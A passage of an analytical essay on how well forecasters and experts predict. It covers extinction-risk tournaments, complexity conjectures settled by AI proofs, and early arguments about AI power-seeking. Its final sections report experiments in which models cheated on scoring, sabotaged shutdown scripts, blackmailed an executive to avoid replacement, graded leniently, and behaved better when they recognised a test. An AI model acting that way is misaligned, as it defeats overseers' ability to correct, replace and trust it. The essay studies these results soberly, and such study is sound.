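Across the 38 early questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat the public, but individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. The correlations between accuracy on these questions and long-term forecasts, including those of extinction, were all close to zero. The early answers therefore don't show which group to trust, though 38 questions that a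 simple rule could answer well are a weak test of skill.

More recent results on AI favour the experts. The writer Benjamin Todd, who argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, for example, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026.

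Todd had already taken a side on the subject, but the wrong forecasts he lists include his own. He had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent by September. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, however, describes a survey whose median forecast for the same test at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, which was almost exactly right. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

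If superforecasters were wrong about the speed of AI, their forecasts of extinction may be too low, but their own answers suggest a limit to the error. After the tournament, 78 of them estimated the risk of extinction if AI that could cheaply replace human labour arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts' median rose from 2 to 6 per cent. The experts' estimate was still six times as high, compared with about nine times before, so most of the disagreement is about what advanced AI would do once it existed.

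### Whether governments should use these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a probability must come from counting similar past events, from a well-tested theory or from personal judgement. For extinction from AI, only judgement is available, and nobody can show that anyone's judgement is accurate for such small probabilities. By the 3/N rule, showing that a forecast of 3 per cent was too high would take about 100 independent events, each given that chance, with none of them happening.

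*False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) replies to Nassim Taleb and colleagues, who favour precaution against extreme events over attempts to forecast them. The paper concedes that superforecasters earned their reputation on events that specialists judged 10 to 90 per cent likely, and that the benefit of their methods probably shrinks towards zero as events become rarer, though nobody has tested how rare events must be before it disappears. Its strongest argument is that precaution also depends on probabilities. A government can't guard against every imaginable disaster, and when it chooses which ones to guard against, it is implicitly judging how likely they are.

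Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would remove a danger that would do $100 trillion of damage. A government that weighs only expected costs and turns the measure down is acting as though the danger were less likely than 1 in 10,000. Superforecasters and experts both put the risk from AI far above that, so their disagreement would not affect the decision. If the measure cost $1 trillion, the threshold would be 1 per cent, and the measure would be justified on the experts' estimate of 3 per cent but not on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent.

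Rough probabilities are therefore good enough for some decisions and useless for others. In the tournament, for example, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks, despite their different forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Their objection is strongest against costly policies that depend on one figure. The survey of graduates strengthens it, because an estimate that can fall a millionfold when the question changes could end up above or below almost any threshold.

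The philosopher David Thorstad (2021) raises a different doubt in *The Scope of Longtermism*, an essay on whether concern for the distant future should guide what people do now. He points out that nobody has a record of successful forecasts over very long periods, and that many experienced forecasters doubt that such forecasting is possible. The best answer is that extinction is permanent, so someone who judges that a measure will prevent it this century does not have to trace the effects through the next thousand years to know that they will be large. Forecasters may not even need to forecast as far ahead as 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that forecasts good for only one to five years would still save many lives, if people kept revising them and acted on the warnings.

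This answer works better for claims about the lives of people alive now than for claims about a vast future. Thorstad has shown elsewhere that if every century carries the same risk of extinction, removing all of this century's risk adds only one century, on average, to humanity's future. The benefit is much larger only if later centuries are safer than this one, which is itself a very long-range forecast.

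Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to who judges the risk. Research on existential risk is concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors provide much of the money. Cremer and Kemp also argue that the field's most influential definitions contain values that most people do not share. Under one definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe. They want researchers to separate the study of extinction from theories about what makes the future valuable, and to give the public more say.

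The tournament partly met the first demand, because it defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people alive, and anyone can agree on whether that has happened. Its many superforecasters from outside the field gave much lower estimates than the experts, which suggests that Cremer and Kemp are right to worry about who gets asked. But a more representative panel would not necessarily be more accurate, because the public did far worse than either group on the questions with known answers.

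The public has a stronger claim to decide how much risk to accept. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers suggest that forecasters should estimate probabilities while policymakers decide when to sound the alarm. In their illustration, superforecasters who want to catch half of all real threats must accept false alarms in 16 per cent of harmless cases. To catch 84 per cent of threats, they must accept false alarms in half of harmless cases. Better forecasting can improve this trade-off, but it can't determine how many false alarms people should accept to catch one threat in time.

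## Unproved conjectures in theoretical computer science

Forecasts of extinction by 2100 will be hard to check for decades. Theoretical computer scientists have also relied for decades on beliefs they could not check, but a proof can suddenly settle such a belief, and in 2026 AI systems settled a great many within a few months. Shimi borrowed strategies from this field for arguments about AI. The field now offers a rare chance to compare what experts believed with what was true.

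Theoretical computer scientists study how much time or memory a computer needs to solve a problem. Many of their central conjectures concern every possible algorithm (a step-by-step method), including those nobody has thought of. Even if a million algorithms fail to solve a problem quickly, infinitely many remain untested, so no finite set of trials can show that the problem is hard.

### P versus NP

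Suppose a host is choosing from 100 possible guests, subject to many rules. Each rule gives three conditions, at least one of which must hold, such as "Ann comes, or Bob stays away, or Carol comes". Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT. Checking a proposed guest list against the rules is easy, but finding a list that satisfies them all seems much harder. There are 2^100 possible lists, and a computer that tried a trillion every second would need 40 billion years to try them all. Cleverer algorithms can skip most of the lists, but nobody has found an algorithm that is fast for every set of rules.

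P is the set of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the number of steps grows with the square of the size, for example, doubling the size makes the job take four times as long. Choosing party guests by trying every possible guest list takes longer than polynomial time, because each extra candidate doubles the number of lists. NP is the set of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, but no one has proved whether every problem in NP is also in P, which would mean that solutions that are easy to check are always easy to find. Most computer scientists believe that the answer is no, or P ≠ NP.

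### Reductions, barriers and smoothed analysis

Computer scientists have been unable to prove that problems like 3-SAT are hard, but they have shown that many of these problems are either all hard or all easy. They did this with reductions, which are quick ways to turn any case of one problem into a case of another.

For example, the clique problem is to find a given number of dots in a network that are all linked to one another. The host's problem becomes a clique problem if each rule is drawn as three dots, one for each condition, and two dots are linked whenever they come from different rules and do not contradict each other (as "Bob comes" and "Bob stays away" do). With 400 rules, a suitable guest list exists exactly when 400 of the dots are all linked to one another. A fast algorithm for the clique problem would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, so if 3-SAT is hard, the clique problem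 is hard too.

In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved that every problem in NP reduces to deciding whether a set of logical rules can all be satisfied. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Lance Fortnow, the computer scientist William Gasarch gives as one reason to believe P ≠ NP that many people have looked for a fast algorithm and failed. Gasarch, who has long collected opinions on P versus NP, is more impressed that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, a restricted form of Cook and Levin's problem, would yield fast algorithms for every other problem in NP. Reductions also make the failures more informative, because people working on timetables, delivery routes and circuit design have all been attacking the same problem, often without knowing it.

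Barrier results show the limits of particular methods of proof. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving every computer an oracle, a device that instantly answers one type of question. They described one oracle that would make P equal to NP and another that would make them different. Many standard methods of proof would still work if every computer had the same oracle, so they cannot settle P versus NP. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that a large family of proofs, which they called natural proofs, could settle the question only if some widely trusted codes were breakable.

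These results are also a reason to treat the failure to prove P ≠ NP as only weak evidence against it. If the usual methods cannot work, decades of failure are to be expected even if the conjecture is true.

Smoothed analysis explains why some algorithms work much better than theory suggests. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the most profitable mix of products for a factory. The possible plans form a many-sided shape, and the method moves from corner to corner, improving the plan at each step. It is fast in practice, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed cases in which it visits every corner. With 50 variables, that means 2^50 corners, about a thousand trillion.

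In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng analyzed one version of the simplex method by adding a little random noise to the numbers in the problem and averaging the running time over the noise. Even for the worst starting problem, the average was polynomial. For example, if an algorithm usually takes 1,000 steps but takes a billion on a few rare inputs, and noise produces one of those inputs only once in 10 million tries, the average is about 1,100 steps. Real prices and measurements contain some noise, so a factory using the method is very unlikely to meet a bad case by accident. But the result doesn't cover other versions of the method, and it gives no protection against an opponent who chooses the exact numbers.

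### Codes that depend on unproved hardness

Cryptographers have to worry about such opponents, and they rely on problems that nobody has proved to be hard. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is easier than finding the factors of 8,633. The difference is enormous for primes hundreds of digits long, and the widely used RSA system depends on it.

Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that RSA is safe. It would mean that NP contains some hard problems, but factoring might not be one of them, and most experts doubt that factoring is as hard as 3-SAT. A code also needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to break, whereas P ≠ NP concerns only the worst cases. These can be very rare, as they are for the simplex method.

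Confidence in a code therefore comes mainly from years of failed attacks, and it can disappear quickly. SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys that was designed to resist quantum computers, grew out of a 2011 proposal. In July 2022 the US standards agency NIST kept it as a candidate for standardization. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

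Their attack used a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Most of the people behind the failed attacks of the previous eleven years had not thought of using it, so those attacks were not independent tests. The successful attack also needed extra information that SIKE revealed about each secret. It did not solve the more general mathematical problem behind SIKE.

The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #197* that in December 2026 the US government and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to codes that resist quantum computers. Most of those codes rely on assumptions that cryptographers have studied for less time than they have studied factoring. One precaution is to combine an old code with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. Like adding a second safety argument for a collider, this works only to the extent that the two codes would fail for different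 reasons.

### The Mertens conjecture

Mathematicians can sometimes check a conjecture on a vast number of cases, but even that may prove little. The Mertens conjecture, which Franz Mertens published in 1897, concerns a total calculated from the whole numbers up to n, leaving out any that are divisible by a square larger than 1, such as 4, 8 and 9. Each remaining number adds 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and subtracts 1 if it has an odd number. When n is 10, the numbers 1, 6 and 10 each add 1, while 2, 3, 5 and 7 each subtract 1, so the total is −1. Mertens conjectured that for every n above 1 the total stays between −√n and √n.

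The Mertens conjecture says that for every n above 1, the sum of the Möbius function from 1 to n stays between −√n and √n. By 1979 computers had confirmed this for every n up to 7.8 billion, and they later reached 10^16. In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved the conjecture false. Their proof showed that the sum must exceed √n by about 6 per cent for some n, but did not identify a specific n. The counterexamples are so large that the computer checks would have given the same results whether the conjecture was true or false.

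Theory was a better guide than the computations. The running total behaves a little like a count of heads minus tails in a long series of coin tosses, though it strays less, and number theorists had no good reason to expect it to stay within such a neat limit forever. The conjecture was also stronger than needed to imply the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about how prime numbers are distributed, so its failure did not make that hypothesis false. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis.

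### Beliefs that turned out to be right

Gasarch has polled computer scientists on P versus NP three times. In 2002, 61 of 100 respondents thought P ≠ NP, 9 thought P = NP, and most of the others gave no opinion. The share choosing P ≠ NP rose to 83 per cent in 2012 and 88 per cent in 2019. This rise doesn't necessarily reflect growing confidence, because the share among respondents who chose a side was 87 per cent in 2002 and 88 per cent in 2019. Among those Gasarch counted as experts in 2019, the share was 99 per cent.

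That question is still open, but several related ones were settled in 2026. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. It concerns a network of people who each choose one of many colours, with a rule on each link that lets either person's colour determine the other's. If all the rules can hold together, a solution is easy to find by picking a colour for one person, following the links, and trying another colour if that fails. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard once a few rules must fail. With enough colours, even telling networks where 99 per cent of the rules can hold together from those where at most 1 per cent can is as hard as solving 3-SAT.

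Experts disagreed about this conjecture. An algorithm from 2010 encouraged doubters by solving such problems faster than many people had thought possible. In 2018, Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra proved a weaker version of the conjecture, which gave its supporters more hope. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident in the conjecture, but that a disproof was unlikely in the near future. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recalls that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, never doubted it, though many of her colleagues did.

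Gasarch was less successful at predicting when the proof would come. According to Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), he guessed in 2006 that it would come by 2011, and in 2016 that it would come by 2026. In January 2026 he thought it was still 10 to 20 years away.

OpenAI also proved L = BPL. L is the set of problems that a computer can solve with very little memory, and BPL is the set it can solve with equally little memory if it can also toss random coins and is allowed a small chance of error. The result means that the coin tosses don't let the computer solve any more problems. Aaronson writes that the truth of L = BPL was "never in serious doubt".

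On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. The problem concerns two functions of a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 grid, each function combines 20!, or about 2.4 quintillion, such products. A shortcut computes the determinant in several thousand steps, but the best known methods for the permanent take around 2^20, or about a million, and the number of steps roughly doubles with each extra row and column. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that no polynomial-sized calculation could produce the permanent.

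Most experts expected VP ≠ VNP to be true but did not foresee how it would be proved. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that a long-running programme had tried to separate the permanent from the determinant using algebraic geometry. Anthropic's proof uses almost no algebraic geometry and relies partly on diagonalization, one of the field's oldest techniques, which constructs an object that differs from every item on a list. Fortnow adds that the method does not extend to ordinary computers, which can do much more than add and multiply.

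### Widely held conjectures that failed

Other beliefs did much worse. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was a stronger version of P ≠ NP, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It held that the time needed for 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables (guests, in the example) and c is some constant above zero. Hundreds of papers relied on it. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the time that OpenAI's algorithm takes, apart from a smaller factor, as

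2^(O(n log log n ÷ √log n))

The O allows for an unknown constant multiplier. If that multiplier is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is 0.97n for a million variables and falls below 0.5n only above about 10^77 variables. The hypothesis was false, but this algorithm would make little difference to a host with 100 guests. It also gives nothing new for many other problems in NP, such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route, because turning them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

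Researchers soon found simpler proofs of the same result, as Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. The theorems that assumed ETH still hold as conditional statements, but they no longer give a reason to believe their conclusions. Some of those conclusions may be true anyway.

Ryan Williams of MIT, a prominent sceptic of ETH, told AFP that he felt vindicated, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Paturi's first reaction was surprise. Williams had especially doubted a still stronger version, which held that no algorithm could do much better than trying all 2^n possibilities once the rules were allowed to be longer. In an interview quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, he said that similar problems had faster algorithms, so he saw no reason why this one should not. His attempts to refute the hypothesis kept failing,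 but they led him to faster algorithms for other problems.

Two conjectures about easier problems also failed in October. 3SUM is the problem of finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two of n places. Simple methods take about n² steps for 3SUM and n³ for APSP, and most experts thought nobody could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Vassilevska Williams, 2026) sets out algorithms that lower them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Gasarch credits the algorithms to Anthropic. For a list of a billion numbers, n² is only 1.7 per cent larger than n^1.9992. But reductions can turn a fast algorithm for one problem into a fast algorithm for another, so the discovery also refuted a string of related conjectures.

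Some of the unexpected results did not concern hardness assumptions. OpenAI's model found a way to multiply n-digit numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, a limit few people had expected anyone to beat. It also showed that a quantum computer with a suitable oracle can carry out any quantum operation efficiently, which Aaronson calls the opposite of what most experts expected. In May another OpenAI model had refuted a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among n points on a plane. The writer Alberto (2026) says in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture.

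| Claim | What most experts expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| L = BPL | True, with almost no doubt | True |
| VP ≠ VNP | True | True |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Divided | True |
| Exponential time hypothesis | True, with some prominent sceptics | False |
| No much faster algorithm for 3SUM | True | False |
| No much faster algorithm for APSP | True | False |
| Multiplication takes at least n log n steps | True | False |
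| Some quantum operations are hard even with an oracle | True | False |
| Erdős's limit on equal distances | True | False |

### A selective sample

Experts were right about two of these eight claims on which they mostly agreed, but this does not mean that three-quarters of the field's beliefs are false. According to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, and the company released 372 groups of results. The problems it could not solve provide no evidence about whether the experts were right. Commentators also pick out the results that surprised them, and the table relies on their choices.

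False claims that a problem is hard are also easier to settle than true ones. One fast algorithm is enough to refute such a claim, but a proof must rule out every possible algorithm. Suppose experts hold 200 such beliefs and are right about 180 of them. If an AI system can prove 5 per cent of the true ones and refute 60 per cent of the false ones, it will prove 9 and refute 12. More than half of the settled beliefs will be false, although the experts were right about 90 per cent of the full set. In the table, only VP ≠ VNP rules out a whole class of algorithms, and it does so only because that class is limited to addition and multiplication. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows that a problem is as hard as 3-SAT, but 3-SAT would not be hard if P = NP.

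The sample is still good evidence that wide agreement among experts does not make a conjecture nearly certain. It also suggests more distrust of conjectures that a tiny improvement in algorithms could refute. The conjectures about 3SUM, APSP and multiplication were of this kind, because each set the limit at or very near the running time of the best algorithms then known. Refuting P ≠ NP would take a much larger improvement, since an algorithm for an NP-complete problem would have to run in polynomial time.

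Gasarch had noticed another weakness two years earlier, in a draft he did not publish until November 2026. He believed the 3SUM conjecture, the APSP conjecture and ETH, but wished that each had something like the Cook-Levin theorem to support it. Only 15 to 20 problems were known to be equivalent to 3SUM, which meant that far fewer people had tested the conjecture indirectly, by working on an equivalent problem, than had tested P ≠ NP that way. After the refutations he suggested weaker replacements, such as a minimum exponent of 1.5 for 3SUM, and joked that AI might soon beat that too. Weakening a conjecture is reasonable if the new version has its own support, but people who do so after every refutation are no longer learning much from the refutations.

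Aaronson has put numbers on what the year's results mean for P ≠ NP. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), he says that the refutation of ETH lowered his confidence from 97 to 95 per cent, and that the proof of VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96. The drop looks too small at first. If P = NP, then ETH must be false. Someone who gave P ≠ NP a 97 per cent chance, and thought ETH 90 per cent likely if P ≠ NP, should fall to 76 per cent on learning only that ETH is false:

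0.97 × 0.1 ÷ (0.97 × 0.1 + 0.03) ≈ 0.76

But Aaronson also learned that the new algorithm is barely faster than exponential. Such a small improvement would not be very surprising even if P ≠ NP. By Bayes' rule, his confidence in P ≠ NP should fall from 97 to 95 per cent if the news was about 1.7 times as likely with P = NP as without it. Both the 1.7 and the initial 97 per cent are matters of judgement.

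## Predictions about AI systems that did not yet exist

A proof can settle a conjecture in computer science but not how an unbuilt machine will behave. Philosophers and AI researchers still tried to predict the behavior of advanced AI systems long before computers could hold a conversation. They looked for conclusions general enough to apply to almost any such system, whatever its design or purpose. AI systems can now plan, write programs and act on a computer by themselves, so researchers can begin to test some of these forecasts.

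### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The systems would try to improve themselves, keep their goals unchanged, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. Omohundro wrote that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to copy itself onto other machines unless its designers took special precautions. The robot could not win games while switched off, and more computers would help it find better moves, so it would not need to fear death or enjoy power to behave this way.

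*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave this argument its standard name, instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims, such as survival, would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom added several qualifications: the final goal must extend into the future, an agent that can easily copy itself may not care about any particular copy, and an agent might change its own goals, for example to persuade others that it will keep a bargain. Bostrom also expected more intelligent agents to be better at recognising what would help them, so the tendency should become more visible as systems improve.

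Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, which can serve any end. Even if moral truths would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, a system could plan very well without grasping them. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. It suggests that people can't count on intelligence to bring good goals with it. The instrumental convergence thesis suggests that many other goals would give a system reasons to gain resources and stay switched on, but neither thesis includes an estimate of how likely this is.

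### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into mathematics. As a toy example, suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or walk into a hallway, from which it can enter the kitchen or the garden and stay there. Its goal is a set of values for the three places where it can end up. If the values are 3, 2 and 1, there are six possible goals:

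| Off | Kitchen | Garden | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best for four of the six goals. With nine rooms off the hallway, it would be best for nine goals in ten.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many goals. If each place has a random value between 0 and 1, the average is 1/2 for a robot that is off and 2/3 for a robot that is in a hallway and can choose the better of two rooms.

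The theorem covers much more complicated environments. Any goal assigns values to outcomes, and rearranging those values in every possible way produces a set of goals. If an agent faces an irreversible choice, and one branch contains a copy of everything on the other plus additional options, the larger branch will be best for at least as many of these goals as the smaller one. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. Avoiding the ghosts is therefore best for most goals, including those unrelated to the game's usual score.

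The theorem applies to perfect decision-makers in finite environments they can observe completely. Turner and Tadepalli later extended it to many imperfect decision-makers in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, provided changing their goal can redirect their behaviour. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that far-sighted agents would gather resources at others' expense, and said they did not yet understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else.

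A bigger gap lies between counting goals and training a system, because the theorem counts every rearrangement equally and training does not pick goals at random. Turner later criticised this kind of counting in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, using neural networks trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition. There are 100 million possible pairs, and almost every function that gets the 992 examples right gets most of the others wrong. Someone counting functions would expect the networks to fail, but they learned to add. One reader objected that the people Turner was criticising do not count functions in this way. Those people would still need to know how often training produces each kind of network, which nobody can yet calculate.

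### Thorstad's critique

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help with most goals, that intelligent agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. A catastrophe requires the third claim, but the theorem is closest to the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it.

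Thorstad also shows that the counting can easily produce a different answer. Suppose the designers replace the robot's "off" state with Dreamland, ten connected rooms where it can only count sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland contains 10 of the 12 places where the robot can end up, so the best place will be in Dreamland for five-sixths of the rearranged goals. If the theorem is a guide to behaviour, designers can make robots harmless by adding rooms. It seems more likely that the robot would see that the ten rooms are practically the same as being off, in which case the number of places is not a good guide to its behaviour.

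This is a convincing objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but Thorstad's positive case for optimism is weaker. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner, and it refused on moral grounds. That counts against the old picture of AI as a machine that takes instructions literally, but a model's answer to a question may not match what it does when its actions are scored.

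### Three analogies from computer science

Shimi's 2021 post compared arguments like these to results in theoretical computer science. Shimi used smoothed analysis, which averages an algorithm's running time over small random changes to its input, as the model for instrumental convergence. The post pictured goals that give no reason to seek power as narrow peaks in a flat landscape, so that developers who miss a peak slightly will land on a goal that does give such a reason.

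This adds a clear idea of what would make the problem hard, but Turner's theorem does not establish it. The theorem concerns rearrangements of values, which can be drastic, whereas smoothed analysis concerns small changes. Suppose the robot values being off at 10, the kitchen at 2 and the garden at 1. Changing each value by up to 1 never alters its best move, but four of the six possible arrangements of the values do. Shimi saw this weakness and suggested that critics could argue that only small changes are realistic, or that developers aim specifically at the peaks.

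Shimi's second example was Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once someone optimises for it. Someone who always puts on running shoes before a run could measure exercise by counting how often they put the shoes on, but maximising that count would mean spending the day putting shoes on and taking them off. One objection is that human values keep changing, so there is no fixed target for a measure to miss. Shimi answered with the logic of reductions, arguing that if hitting a fixed target is hard, hitting a moving one must be at least as hard.

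That moves the debate to a clearer question, though Shimi admitted that people dispute the answer. A computer scientist would have to show how to turn any solution for moving targets into one for fixed targets. Some moving targets may be easier, as when people come to like whatever they are given. Goodhart's law is also only a tendency. Some measures hold up well under pressure, so there is no proof that fixed targets are hard, and therefore no hardness result to transfer to moving ones.

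Last, Shimi compares the orthogonality thesis to the barrier results on P versus NP, which show that certain methods of proof cannot succeed. In the same way, the thesis rules out the argument that a very capable AI will do what people really want because it will understand what that is. Minor exceptions, such as goals too complex for a simple mind, don't matter as long as the thesis still rules out that argument.

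This is the most useful of the three analogies because it shows how limited the thesis is. The orthogonality thesis is not evidence that AI systems will have bad goals, just as a barrier to proving P ≠ NP is not evidence that P = NP. It also doesn't undermine arguments for optimism that rely on more than intelligence, such as the argument that AI systems will behave well because developers train them on human writing and correct their mistakes. But the barrier results are theorems, whereas the orthogonality thesis rests on philosophical argument.

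*Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (Shimi, 2022) describes instrumental convergence as a "qualitative" prediction about how the world changes when something optimises it strongly. Such a prediction is hard to score because it gives a direction but no size or date.

### Gaming the score

As predicted, AI systems have exploited flaws in how people score them. Simple systems did so years ago. One agent was rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head, which blocked its view of them.

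In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30 per cent) at one set of programming tasks and 8 of 1,087 (0.7 per cent) at another. In the first set the model could see the whole scoring program, which probably explains much of the difference. In one case it found the answer the scoring program had already calculated and submitted that. METR asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time.

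Later that year, to test for cheating, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues changed programming tasks so that the automatic checks contradicted the written instructions. A model that followed the instructions would fail every task, so any pass meant that it had cheated. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of one set of tasks.

Pessimists and optimists both expected something like these results, so the results are weak evidence for either side over the other. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject predictions of catastrophe but list this behaviour among the most plausible future risks. The early theory was also ambiguous. Omohundro expected almost all systems to protect the way they measure their own success. A model that tampers with its scoring seems to do the opposite, unless the score was never its real goal.

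o3's answers are more informative. They count against the idea that systems misbehave only because they misunderstand what people want. Bostrom's distinction between intelligence and goals allows for a system that can describe the user's wishes correctly and still act against them.

### Resisting shutdown

Experiments have also tested the more distinctive prediction that AI systems would resist being shut down. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 when it was explicitly told to allow it. Some later models did so in as many as 97 per cent of runs under certain wordings. In 2026 Palisade put a language model in charge of a robot dog with a physical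 shutdown button, and the model interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models had received conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When they told the models that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade then found that some other models still resisted when given clearer instructions, and that telling models they would never run again could make resistance more common.

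A system that blocks a shutdown to finish its work is doing what Bostrom described, even if its orders were confusing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the idea, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". But if one extra sentence can remove the tendency, it is easier to remove than the early arguments would lead one to expect. Omohundro's definition also covers this case, because it makes an exception for drives that someone has explicitly counteracted. That exception makes the prediction harder to refute but less informative.

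In Anthropic's June 2025 experiments with 16 models, a model with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. In control runs with no threat of replacement and no conflict between the model's goal and the company's, the models did their jobs without harming anyone.

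The controls show that the threat or the conflict caused the blackmail, but not that a model would do this in ordinary work. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and knew of no such case in real use. Some models also used blackmail when told that their replacement would have the same goals. Bostrom's argument implies that an agent has much less reason to resist replacement in that case. Imitation of human behaviour, or of stories about threatened machines, would explain this blackmail better.

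Barnett and colleagues say the bad AI behaviour that pessimists cite fits "human drives" better than alien ones. An Anthropic experiment described in the newsletter *Changing Lanes* is consistent with this view. Models grading transcripts gave favourable verdicts about 74 per cent of the time when an unfavourable verdict would get the author "punished", but only 3 per cent of the time when a favourable one would. The models were apparently trying to spare the authors rather than to protect themselves or gain power.

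But "human drives" is a very flexible explanation. Humans lie, cheat, seize power and sacrifice themselves, so almost anything a model does will resemble something people do. Popper saw the same weakness in Adler's psychology. Human-like motives would also be little comfort in a system far more powerful than any person.

### Tests that the system recognises

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This comparison alone can't show that recognising the test caused the difference, because the runs may have differed in other ways.

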